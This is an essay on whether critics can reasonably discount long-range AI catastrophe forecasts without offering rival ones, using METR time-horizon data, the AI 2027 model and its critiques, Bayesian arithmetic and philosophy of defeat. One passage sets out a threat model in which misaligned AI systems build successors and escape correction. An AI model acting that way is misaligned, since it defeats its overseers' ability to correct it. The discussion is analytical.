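# Doubting a long-range catastrophe forecast without offering a rival one

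## What does it mean to discount a forecast without replacing it?

A long-range catastrophe forecast is a claim that something very harmful may happen years or decades from now, such as a pandemic that kills a large part of humanity or AI systems that people can no longer control. Forecasters usually cite some evidence, often a curve that has climbed steadily for years. Critics often reply in general terms that nobody can extrapolate such a process, or that the world is too complicated to predict that far ahead. Many of them give no forecast of their own, which leaves a listener unsure whether to discard the original estimate, halve it, or keep it and worry a little less.

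Forecasters say that critics should offer a model of their own, but critics answer that an unreliable forecast deserves no weight, whether or not they can replace it.

Most of the current dispute is about AI. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published a detailed scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI, invited readers to counter it and planned cash prizes for the best alternative scenarios. The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the coauthors, later demanded in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that doubters name their model or accept a default. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead put the burden of proof on the forecaster. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, nobody would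 take the possibility seriously, and people would ask to see the evidence.

### The links of a forecast

A long-range catastrophe forecast usually has four parts: a measured trend, an extrapolation of that trend, a threshold where danger begins, and a chain of events that leads from the threshold to the harm.

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers pay skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. They then run an AI model on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its success rate to the human working time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which, on this curve, it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for two hours, as METR's *Task-Completion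 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months across 11 leading models released between 2019 and 2025.

The second link extends the trend into the future. In the same paper, the researchers estimated when a model would manage software tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. If the trend continued and carried over to real work, they expected this between mid-2028 and mid-2030, with 80% confidence, or as early as 2027 if the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 held. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) puts the longest measured horizon at the start of 2026 at about five hours. Five doublings would raise that to 160 hours. They would take about three years at seven months each, or twenty months at the four-month doubling time given in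 Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A long time horizon does no harm by itself, so the forecaster also needs a threshold. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses several. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes one, the "Automated Coder", as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear how long a horizon this requires, and that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. With a four-month doubling time, lowering the required horizon from three years of human work to one would bring the forecast date forward by about six months, even if the trend stayed the same.

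The last part of the forecast is the chain from threshold to harm. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", good enough for a company to prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers, will likely arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. It then argues that companies are not on track to align such a system (make it reliably pursue the goals they intend), and that letting a misaligned one build its own successors would put humanity in an extremely bad position. For an actual catastrophe to follow, the successors would have to be misaligned too, have the means to do great damage, and escape correction.

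Suppose a critic says that nobody can extrapolate a nonlinear process. This objection applies only to the second link. It doesn't affect METR's measurements, because they describe models that already exist. It also has no bearing on what an AI company would need before it dismissed its engineers, or on what a misaligned system could do.

Doubting one step in a forecast lowers the probability of the whole, but only by a limited amount. A listener who halves the probability that the trend continues should reduce the probability of the catastrophe by at most half, and by less if the catastrophe could also happen another way. The objection to extrapolation also weakens as the period being extrapolated gets shorter. In March 2025, month-long tasks were forecast to be several years away. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues were forecasting little more than a year ahead. They extended several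 different series, including the speed-up that AI company staff report and the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation, and got dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The agreement between these dates supports their forecast somewhat, but less than it seems to, because a critic of extrapolation would object to every series for the same reason.

Other critics question other steps in the argument, usually with figures. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A jump in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. This casts doubt on the measurement and matters to anyone who treats a steady doubling as steady progress. However, *Robustness check of METR's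 time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the human timings in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, though individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3. METR warned in May 2026 that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's November evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added in the title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

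Another reason to discount a forecast is the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the time horizons implied by the METR trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as those seen at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those seen at Google. METR's staff also asked models to design new AI evaluations and, according to Newsroom America, judged none of the results useful. This kind of evidence bears directly on forecasts whose threshold is an AI that can replace researchers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, question a later step, from AI's capabilities to its effects. They accept that AI is transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change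 to determine how quickly its effects occur.

### Three things that discounting can mean

People who "discount" a forecast may lower their credence in it, which is the probability, from 0 to 1, that they give to its being true. They may decline to state a credence at all because they think any number would be meaningless. Or they may decline to act on the forecast and keep the plans they would have had without it.

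These kinds of discounting don't have to occur together. A person can give a catastrophe a 10% chance and still do nothing because every available remedy looks worse than the risk, while someone who refuses to name any figure may still buy insurance. An argument for one kind of discounting may therefore not support the others, and much confusion comes from switching between them. The economist Tyler Cowen did all three in one essay (Cowen, 2023), recommending "radical agnosticism" about AI, rating every specific scenario as unlikely, and concluding that society should "take the plunge".

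Narayanan and Kapoor are more careful. Their main claim is of the second kind: governments should not rely on anyone's figure for the risk of extinction from AI. They say this does not mean governments should do nothing, and they favour policies that help across a range of possible risks. But they also make two other claims. They argue for a lower credence by listing reasons why forecasters may overestimate the risk, such as that people who think AI can change the world are the ones who go into AI research. They also assert that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is itself a forecast about AI catastrophe. A reader commenting under the essay fairly asked how they could know this if forecasts in the area are as unreliable as they say.

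### How evidence moves a credence

Lowering a credence is the only one of the three with exact arithmetic. Take a listener who gives some catastrophe a credence of 2% before hearing the forecaster's argument. That 2% is the prior. The forecaster then presents the evidence. How far it should move the listener depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Suppose the ratio is 20. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, is then just a multiplication, provided the listener works in odds:

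odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

or, writing C for the catastrophe and E for the evidence,

P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

The listener's credence of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Multiplying those odds by 20 gives 20 to 49, which is a probability of 20/(20 + 49), or about 29%.

Counting cases may make this clearer. Suppose the catastrophe comes in 20 of 1,000 situations like the present one. Suppose also that the forecaster's evidence turns up in 60% of those 20, or 12 cases, and in 3% of the other 980, or about 29 cases. (60% is 20 times 3%, as the ratio requires.) The evidence then turns up in about 41 cases, and 12 of them end in catastrophe, which is 29% again. Because the catastrophe started out so improbable, it remains less likely than not, even after evidence that feels strong enough to settle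 the matter. Still, the evidence has raised the chance of disaster from 2% to 29%, which is a large difference to live with.

A critic who wants a lower figure can argue for a lower prior or a lower likelihood ratio. A listener who starts at 0.1% instead of 2% and accepts the same evidence ends at about 2%. A listener who starts at 2% but uses a likelihood ratio of 5 instead of 20 ends at about 9%. If the ratio is 1, the evidence is equally probable either way, and the listener stays at 2%.

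The remark about extrapolation belongs in the second place. We would expect time horizons to double on schedule in a world where AI becomes dangerous in 2028. But we might see much the same in a world where progress stalls in 2027, or where the dangerous level is far higher than anyone supposed. The more probable the curve is in those safer worlds, the closer the ratio comes to 1. The forecaster's ratio of 20 and the critic's ratio of 5 are both judgements, but the two now know that they disagree about this ratio.

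### Why distance and catastrophe make it harder

We can usually find out who judged better by waiting. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts anyone can see who is good at it. People who must decide now can't wait to check a forecast about 2060, and nobody could ever confirm a forecast of extinction, because nobody would be left if it came true.

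A subtler problem is that a good record on elections and wars cannot show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment in which two forecasters predict separate sets of events, and both know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it. The second does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so her estimate of a one-in-a-million risk is ten thousand times too high. Only about one event in a hundred is rare enough for this to matter, and even then the average difference in score is tiny compared with the variation due to luck. Showing with 95% confidence that the first forecaster scores better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score, two common ways of scoring probabilities. If both forecasters predicted the same events,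 the figure for the logarithmic score would fall to something like a hundred thousand, but no human forecaster has a record that long either.

Some links do get quick feedback. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their scenario against its first year and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. Cotra erred in the other direction. In January 2026 her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Within two months METR had estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, though this was a rough estimate with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of this sort, and they think that success at predicting such milestones is real evidence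 of skill. But it is evidence about the trend and its extrapolation, and a forecaster could get every time horizon right through 2027 and still be quite wrong about what a misaligned system would do.

People have mostly had to rely on argument for that last link, and it hasn't changed their views much. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament on existential risks with AI experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Participants tried to persuade one another and could earn money for succeeding, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

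## Can a forecast be weakened without evidence that it is false?

Someone who sees a red-looking object has a reason to think it is red. If they then learn that red lamps are shining on it, and that red lamps can make things of other colours look red, they should stop relying on how the object looks, even though they have no reason to think it isn't red. John Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, used this example to distinguish two ways a reason can lose its force. A rebutting reason is a reason to think the conclusion is false, such as the word of a reliable friend who saw the object in daylight and says it is white. An undercutting reason is a reason to doubt the connection between the evidence and the conclusion. The presence of the lamps is an undercutting reason because the object might look red under them whatever its colour.

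A forecast can face rebutting reasons, which are evidence that it is false, and undercutting reasons, which weaken the evidence for it. If METR's time horizons stopped growing for a year, that would be a rebutting reason against a forecast of superhuman AI in 2028, since a stall is less likely if such an AI is about to arrive. If the answers to METR's tasks had leaked into the models' training data, that would be an undercutting reason, because the time horizons might have grown without any real gain in ability. One discovery can provide both kinds of reason. If METR removed the leaked tasks and found that time horizons had not grown, the forecaster would lose the original evidence and face new evidence against the forecast. The general remark that nobody can extrapolate such processes only undercuts, since it contains no evidence that progress will stop.

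Philosophers disagree about how undercutting works. Sturgeon, in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, describes a woman who tastes milk to check whether it has gone off. Like most people, she relies more on smell than taste, but she believes that smell plays no part. Someone she trusts then tells her that she is having random hallucinations of smell. This gives her a reason to deny that her whole experience of the milk came from its being fine, and on an account close to Pollock's, it should undercut her belief that the milk is fine. Sturgeon thinks she can reasonably keep that belief because she doesn't know that it depends on smell. He concludes that learning that a source is unreliable undercuts a belief only when combined with a further belief about what the first is based on, whereas a rebutting reason works alone. Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects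 each of these claims. Demircioglu (2021), in *On the Very Idea of Undercutting Defeat*, doubts that anyone has an adequate account of undercutting, arguing that if evidence supports a claim, learning something else cannot stop it from doing so.

Sturgeon's example is useful whoever is right. A listener may believe that their worry about AI comes from arguments about misaligned systems when most of it comes from the steepness of METR's curve. They could then hear of a serious fault in the curve and not change their mind, much like the woman with the milk.

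### Back to the prior

Likelihood ratios make undercutting easier to handle. Pollock did not want to treat the strength of an argument as a probability, but Verheij's *Arguments and Their Strength* treats his reasons and defeaters within standard probability theory. Suppose one object in ten in a room is red, and in daylight a red object is 50 times more likely to look red than an object of another color. Someone who sees a red-looking object should then be about 85% sure that it is red. Under red lamps, objects are roughly as likely to look red whether or not they are, so the likelihood ratio drops to 1 and the credence returns to 10%. It doesn't fall to zero, because the lamps don't change how many of the objects are red.

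The same holds for the listener in the running example, who went from 2% to 29% because of the forecaster's evidence. If a critic shows that the evidence is worthless, the listener should return to 2%. Refuting the argument does not justify treating the catastrophe as impossible.

The critic needs a rebutting reason to lower the listener's estimate below 2%, and a failed search might provide one. If able people have looked for years for a sound argument that the danger is real, and would probably have found one if it were, their failure is some evidence of safety. But the critic would have to defend both claims, and neither follows from one particular argument being bad.

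The prior is open to dispute too. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises writers who give an implausible catastrophe a probability of, say, 1% without significant new evidence, and then rely on the enormous stakes to make their case. It argues that strong, initially implausible claims need extensive argument before they get even a modest probability. This complaint is fair against a forecaster who retreats to 2% after every refutation and never explains that figure. A listener who started at 0.1% would go back to 0.1%, though a critic who prefers that prior should explain it as well.

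### When the argument is only probably unsound

Critics seldom prove that an argument is worthless. More often they leave the listener thinking that it may well be. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this situation. An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe has really calculated it on the assumption that the argument is sound. The listener also has to consider what happens if it isn't:

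P(C) = P(C | sound) × P(sound) + P(C | unsound) × P(unsound)

Here C is the catastrophe, as before. In the running example the listener's credence is 29% if the forecaster's argument is sound and 2% if it is unsound. Suppose the critic persuades the listener that there is a 60% chance that it is unsound. Then

P(C) = 0.29 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

The listener's credence drops from 29% to about 13%, which is still more than six times the prior, even though the listener now thinks the argument is probably unsound. Each ten percentage points of doubt about the argument lowers the credence by only 2.7 points. A critic who wants to get the listener below 5% must make them almost 90% sure that the argument is unsound.

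Ord and colleagues had the opposite case in mind, in which experts report that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. In their example, a report puts the probability at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so a reader thinks there is only a one in a thousand chance that it is flawed. Even if it is flawed, the reader puts the probability of the catastrophe at only one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

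The listener in the running example can do the same sum. Suppose experts conclude that the chance of catastrophe is 0.01%, and the listener gives their argument a 20% chance of being unsound, in which case the old 2% applies:

P(C) = 0.0001 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 ≈ 0.004

This is about 0.4%, or 40 times the experts' estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the experts are wrong. So a general distrust of models is not necessarily a reason to worry less, because the objection that nobody can model a process this complicated applies to the reassuring models too.

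*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes the physicist Lisa Randall, who called a prediction of low risk "meaningless" when the uncertainty in its assumptions is much greater than the risk. That seems too strong. In the example above, the experts' report still lowered the listener's estimate from 2% to 0.4%, which is useful reassurance. But the listener can't take the 0.01% at face value, let alone a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰, like the one that Michelangelo Mangano, who coauthored a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned in a talk at Oxford.

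To gauge how often careful arguments are unsound, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that the top ones get. They treat this as a lower bound, since many flawed papers don't warrant retraction. They also separate three ways an argument can fail. The calculation may be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. The model may leave something out, as when the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7. Or the background theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years before anyone knew about radioactive heating.

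One relevant case is a safety argument about a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that the collider might create a form of "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe without visible disaster, and put the risk below two in a billion per year. Their argument had around 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the yearly risk they estimated. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Their repaired argument put the risk even lower, at under one in a trillion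 per year. The physicists' conclusion held up, but they had missed a real flaw in an argument with very high stakes.

A one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument is unsound can swamp an estimate of one in a billion, but it barely changes an estimate of 29%. Ord and colleagues note that their method makes little difference to moderate estimates, but they assume that serious flaws are fairly rare. A critic of a long-range AI forecast therefore needs to show that it is much more likely to be flawed than published science ordinarily is. That may not be hard, since such forecasts rest on far less settled theory than collider physics does, but it requires evidence about the particular forecast.

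### A method that would have raised the alarm anyway

"Models often fail" is a weak objection because it leaves open how they fail. A bad model may exaggerate a danger, miss it, or get the right answer by luck. A critic has a much stronger case if they can show that the forecaster's method would have predicted a catastrophe whether or not the danger was real.

To see how much stronger, suppose that before hearing the forecast the listener thinks there is a 60% chance that the method is unsound. A sound method raises the alarm 80% of the time when the danger is real and 4% of the time when it isn't, which gives the familiar ratio of 20. An unsound method raises the alarm half the time whatever the truth. In 10,000 situations, 200 of which involve real danger, the alarms would fall as follows:

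| | Danger is real | Danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Sound method (4,000 situations) | 64 alarms in 80 | about 157 alarms in 3,920 |
| Unsound method (6,000 situations) | 60 alarms in 120 | 2,940 alarms in 5,880 |

The danger is real in 124 of the about 3,221 alarms, so the listener's credence should be about 4%. This is far below the 13% that the general objection produced and not much above the prior.

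The two results differ because an alarm from such a method is evidence about the method itself. Unsound methods produce 3,000 of the 3,221 alarms, so a listener who hears one should raise their confidence that the method is unsound from 60% to 93%. Using 93% in the formula of Ord and colleagues again gives about 4%. The earlier calculation gave 13% because it left the listener's doubt at 60% after the alarm, which is correct only if sound and unsound methods raise the alarm equally often.

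The argument should therefore be about the rate of false alarms. If unsound methods raised the alarm only 1% of the time, hearing an alarm would count in favour of the method, and the listener would end up at about 23% even after starting with the same 60% doubt. The same reasoning applies to reassurance. A safety review that would have found no danger in any circumstances should hardly change anyone's mind.

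A critic can sometimes measure how often a forecasting model gives false alarms instead of guessing. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, compare several ways of getting confirmation from instruments that are not fully reliable, including calibration. Calibrating a thermometer means testing it on something whose temperature is already known. For a forecasting model, it could mean feeding in data from a world where a forecast of catastrophe would be absurd and seeing whether the model still predicts one.

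### Testing a model with no rival to hand

Statisticians similarly often reject models without waiting for better ones. A record of 100 coin tosses might show 50 heads followed by 50 tails. Independent tosses of a fair coin would switch between heads and tails about 50 times, but this record switches only once. Anyone can conclude that the tosses were not independent, even without knowing what produced the pattern. In practice, statisticians often use a fitted model to generate artificial data, then look for ways the real data differ.

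In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) regard model checking as a crucial part of good Bayesian work. But they argue that checking and revising models fall outside Bayesian confirmation theory, which describes how evidence should shift credence among hypotheses. That theory gives little guidance when every specific hypothesis fits badly and the only one left is the catch-all, "something else happens", which makes no definite predictions. Gelman and Shalizi complain that some theorists have discouraged people from checking their models because the practice doesn't fit the theory.

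A failed check does not refute everything a model implies, however. The statistician George Box famously said that all models are wrong, and Gelman (2008), in *Comment*, likewise assumes his model is wrong and uses checks to learn how it differs from the data. A critic who finds a fault in a forecasting model should try to show whether fixing it changes the date or probability, and by how much.

### The AI 2027 timeline model

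In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model behind the dates in *AI 2027*. The forecasters were trying to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Their simpler model extended the trend in METR's time horizons to the level such a coder would need. The critique and the forecasters' detailed reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), show what doubt can achieve without a rival forecast.

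One of titotal's objections was close to "this method would have raised the alarm anyway". The forecasters had given 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 months, the next about 3.6, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite period:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

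On this curve the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, even without counting any help AI gives to AI research. The date doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so AI systems that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as systems that could manage 15-minute tasks.

The forecasters answered that titotal had changed one input without changing another that should move with it. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI should also start with a much longer doubling time, which would shift the whole curve to the right. This is a reasonable defence of the curve's logic, but the model still depends on a figure that the forecasters chose largely by judgement. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the doublings would add up to 90 months, and at 15% they would add up to 30.

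Another objection came from a model check of the kind Gelman recommends. titotal ran the model backwards and compared the result with the past. The model fitted earlier time horizons poorly and implied that AI tools had once slowed AI research, which contradicted the forecasters' own estimates. The forecasters traced this to a bug. Halfway through a typical run, their code had AI speeding up research about threefold, when they had intended less than twofold. Fixing the bug made the median date for the superhuman coder nine months later. It also made the accelerating curve fit the past much better, although the forecasters admitted that this was partly luck, as they had not run the test before publishing.

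titotal also found that the forecasters' more complicated model did not use its own curve-fitting in the way that readers might suppose. The write-up presented a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, but the dates that went into the simulation were the forecasters' personal estimates, which they had adjusted from that curve. They replied that they had disclosed the adjustment, though not clearly enough. This gives no reason to think that the dates were wrong. It does affect a reader who trusted them more because they seemed to come straight from data. A widely shared graph had a similar problem, since the curve on it did not come from the model at all. The forecasters apologised, and later found a separate bug in the code that drew it.

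titotal never offered a competing date. "I am not going to propose an alternate model," titotal wrote, reasoning that any such model would probably be very shaky too. titotal did write a scenario for the *AI 2027* contest but said it was not a forecast.

The forecasters paid titotal $500 and disagreed with most of the critique. They even came to think that they should have given the accelerating curve more than 45% weight, on the ground that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by definition. Yet when they worked through all the faults that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had identified, and added some smaller improvements of their own, the simpler model's median date moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. In odds, that is a reduction by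 a factor of almost three, and it came from people who had offered no forecast of their own. (The forecasters have since brought their dates forward again, for other reasons.)

Someone who trusts the original model and then learns of its bugs need not go all the way back to their prior if the model has been repaired, because they can also consider the corrected figure. Suppose that without any model they would have given the superhuman coder a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and that the repaired model gives 30%. If they think the repaired model has an even chance of being sound, they should end up at 20%, halfway between the two.

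titotal and the forecasters still disagreed most about where the 10% should come from. titotal advised people to choose plans that are robust to "extreme uncertainty" about AI. The forecasters agreed but found the advice hard to interpret. It could mean spreading the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do what human experts can, evenly over the next thousand years, which would make it negligible for most plans. It could also mean giving at least a little weight to the executives and researchers at AI companies who expect AGI soon. *The practical value of flawed models*, another reply to titotal, argues that extreme uncertainty should leave a non-negligible chance of AGI within our lifetimes, and that titotal had focused on the few people who might be overreacting instead of the many who were doing almost nothing.

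## Does the lack of a rival count in favour of the forecast?

Critics like titotal often hear that it takes a theory to beat a theory. The maxim describes fairly well how scientists choose what to work with. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity allowed. Astronomers kept using the theory for more than half a century, until Einstein produced a better one, but in the meantime they could still suspect that it was not exactly right.

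People can therefore doubt a theory or forecast before anyone has replaced it. The forecaster may then make the weaker claim that the lack of a rival is at least some evidence for the forecast. Whether that is true depends partly on how much probability to leave for ideas nobody has had yet.

### "Something else happens"

In a discussion published in 1962 and partly reprinted in the blog post *G.A. Barnard*, the statistician George Barnard pointed out that probabilities add up to one only over a complete list of possibilities. He didn't think anyone could list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, replied that you can always complete the list with a catch-all, "something else", whose probability is usually very small. Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Nobody knows, because "something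 else" has no definite implications for pennies. Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, was content to give the catch-all a probability of ε, the letter mathematicians use for tiny quantities. Barnard answered that the "choice of letter has an emotional significance" and that ε could be anything up to 1.

Savage thought the catch-all hypothesis was workable as long as one could believe in good faith that it was improbable. That is much harder to believe when the subject is the state of the world in 2040 than when it is a penny.

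A critic can argue for a lower probability of catastrophe without offering a rival forecast, even though probabilities must sum to one. Suppose a critic persuades a listener to lower their estimate from 29% to 13%. The listener's probability of "no catastrophe" then rises from 71% to 87%, and the critic doesn't have to divide that 87% into scenarios. Similarly, people can be 87% sure that their keys are not in their coat without having any idea where the keys are.

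The undivided remainder does cause the problem Barnard raised about the penny, though. To use the forecaster's evidence, the listener needs to know how often it would turn up if no catastrophe were coming, averaged over all the safe situations, including those nobody has imagined. In the running example, 20 of 1,000 situations end in catastrophe, and the evidence turns up in 12 of those 20 and in 3% of the 980 safe ones. Suppose people have thought through only four-fifths of the safe situations, or 784, and the 3% is right for those. The other 196 are safe for reasons nobody has thought of. If the evidence turns up in 3% of them as well, the listener's credence is still 29%. If it turns up in half of them, the credence is 9%, and if it turns up in all of them, 5%. If it never turns up in them, the credence is 34%.

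A forecaster who puts the likelihood ratio at 20 has therefore made a claim about worlds that nobody has described, so it is a bit unfair to ask only the critic to describe them.

Barnard also warned against comparing probabilities that rest on different lists of possible futures. Two forecasters might both report a one-in-three chance of catastrophe, one after considering two possible futures and the other after considering ten, and it isn't clear that the figures mean the same thing. Lindley replied that all probabilities are conditional on something. Egon Pearson, who was also there, suggested that people know this at the start but forget it by the time they reach the answer.

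### When a failed search is evidence

*The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) works out when the lack of a rival supports a theory. They had physics in mind. Physicists were fairly sure from the mid-1980s that the Higgs particle existed, decades before an experiment found it, because no other idea seemed able to make particle physics consistent.

The argument has four variables:

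- T is the claim that the theory is right, in the sense that it fits all past and future observations.
- F is the fact that scientists have searched hard for an alternative and not found one.
- Y is the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them.
- D is the difficulty of finding one, which depends on the searchers' skill and resources as well as on the problem.

An alternative theory has to fit the existing data and lead to different predictions about future experiments. Changing the value of a parameter doesn't make a new theory. By this standard, a forecast of superhuman AI in 2032 is not a rival to the same forecast for 2028, but a theory that AI research will run into some obstacle might be.

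The Higgs theory has no implications for what physicists will think of, so their failure to find an alternative cannot support the theory directly. The support has to come through the number of alternatives that exist. If there are few, a search is more likely to fail, and the theory scientists already have is more likely to be right. A failed search is therefore evidence that alternatives are few, and so indirectly evidence for the theory.

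To prove this, Dawid and colleagues make five assumptions. Once we know how many alternatives exist, the failure of the search tells us nothing more about whether the theory is right. The number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty. A search is no less likely to fail when alternatives are fewer or the problem is harder. The theory is no more likely to be right when it has more alternatives. Finally, there are at least two numbers of alternatives, both with some probability of being the true one, between which the chance of a failed search and the chance that the theory is right really do differ. It follows that

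P(T | F) > P(T)

The proof compares the probability that T and F are both true with what it would be if they were independent:

P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = ½ Σ dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ)

The sum runs over every difficulty j and every pair of numbers i and k. The probability that exactly k alternatives exist is yₖ, and the probability of difficulty j is dⱼ. With k alternatives, the theory is right with probability tₖ, and a search at difficulty j fails with probability fₖⱼ. If i is smaller than k, neither bracket can be negative, and if i is larger, neither can be positive. Their product is therefore never negative, and the fifth assumption makes at least one product positive.

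The theorem allows that there may be infinitely many alternatives, but it fails if the listener is certain that there are. Every term is then zero, no two possible numbers of alternatives are left to compare, and the listener learns nothing from a failed search. It would be hard, though, to be certain that infinitely many truly different accounts of AI progress fit the evidence so far. A critic might point out that the future can unfold in infinitely many ways, but most of those ways differ only in dates and details, so they don't count as separate theories.

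### How much it is worth

The theorem guarantees that the probability rises, but the rise may be too small to notice. Suppose a listener thinks a forecast is equally likely to have few rivals or many. They think it is 50% likely to be right if it has few and 10% likely if it has many, so they start out 30% confident in it.

| What happened | Chance of this if rivals are few | Chance of this if rivals are many | New credence |
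|---|---|---|---|
| One critic offers no rival | 95% | 90% | 30.5% |
| Many able people search for years and find none | 60% | 5% | 47% |
| The same long search, on a problem that may be too hard | 78% | 50% | 34% |

One critic's failure to offer a rival raises the listener's confidence in the forecast by only half a percentage point, because most critics would have no rival ready whether the forecast had few rivals or many. The long search that found no rival raises it by 17 points. Even a perfect search could not raise it above 50%, because the listener thinks the forecast has a 50% chance of being right when its rivals are few.

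In the last row, the listener starts with a 50% credence that the problem is too hard for anyone at present. If it is, the search finds nothing 95% of the time, however many rivals exist. A failed search then raises the listener's credence in the forecast by only 4 percentage points, while raising their credence that the problem is too hard to 75%. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In a post on Oxford University Press's blog, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger add that the support may be negligible when the argument is used on its own.

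Menon's main objection in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2018) is that a proof that a theory's probability goes up is little use to string theorists, who have almost no experimental evidence, unless the rise is more than negligible. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021) that the assumptions needed for a significant rise are plausible in a successful research field. His reply may well work for the Higgs particle, since earlier theories in the same programme had passed many tests. It works much less well for forecasts of human extinction, which have no record of empirical testing. Dawid and colleagues suggest estimating the number of a theory's rivals from how similar theories fared, but they admit that this won't work in philosophy, where theories also lack such a record.

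The assumption that the number of rivals is independent of the problem's difficulty also looks doubtful, since a messy problem may well be both harder to solve and open to more solutions. Herzberg's *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general theorem without this assumption, so the argument can be repaired to meet the objection.

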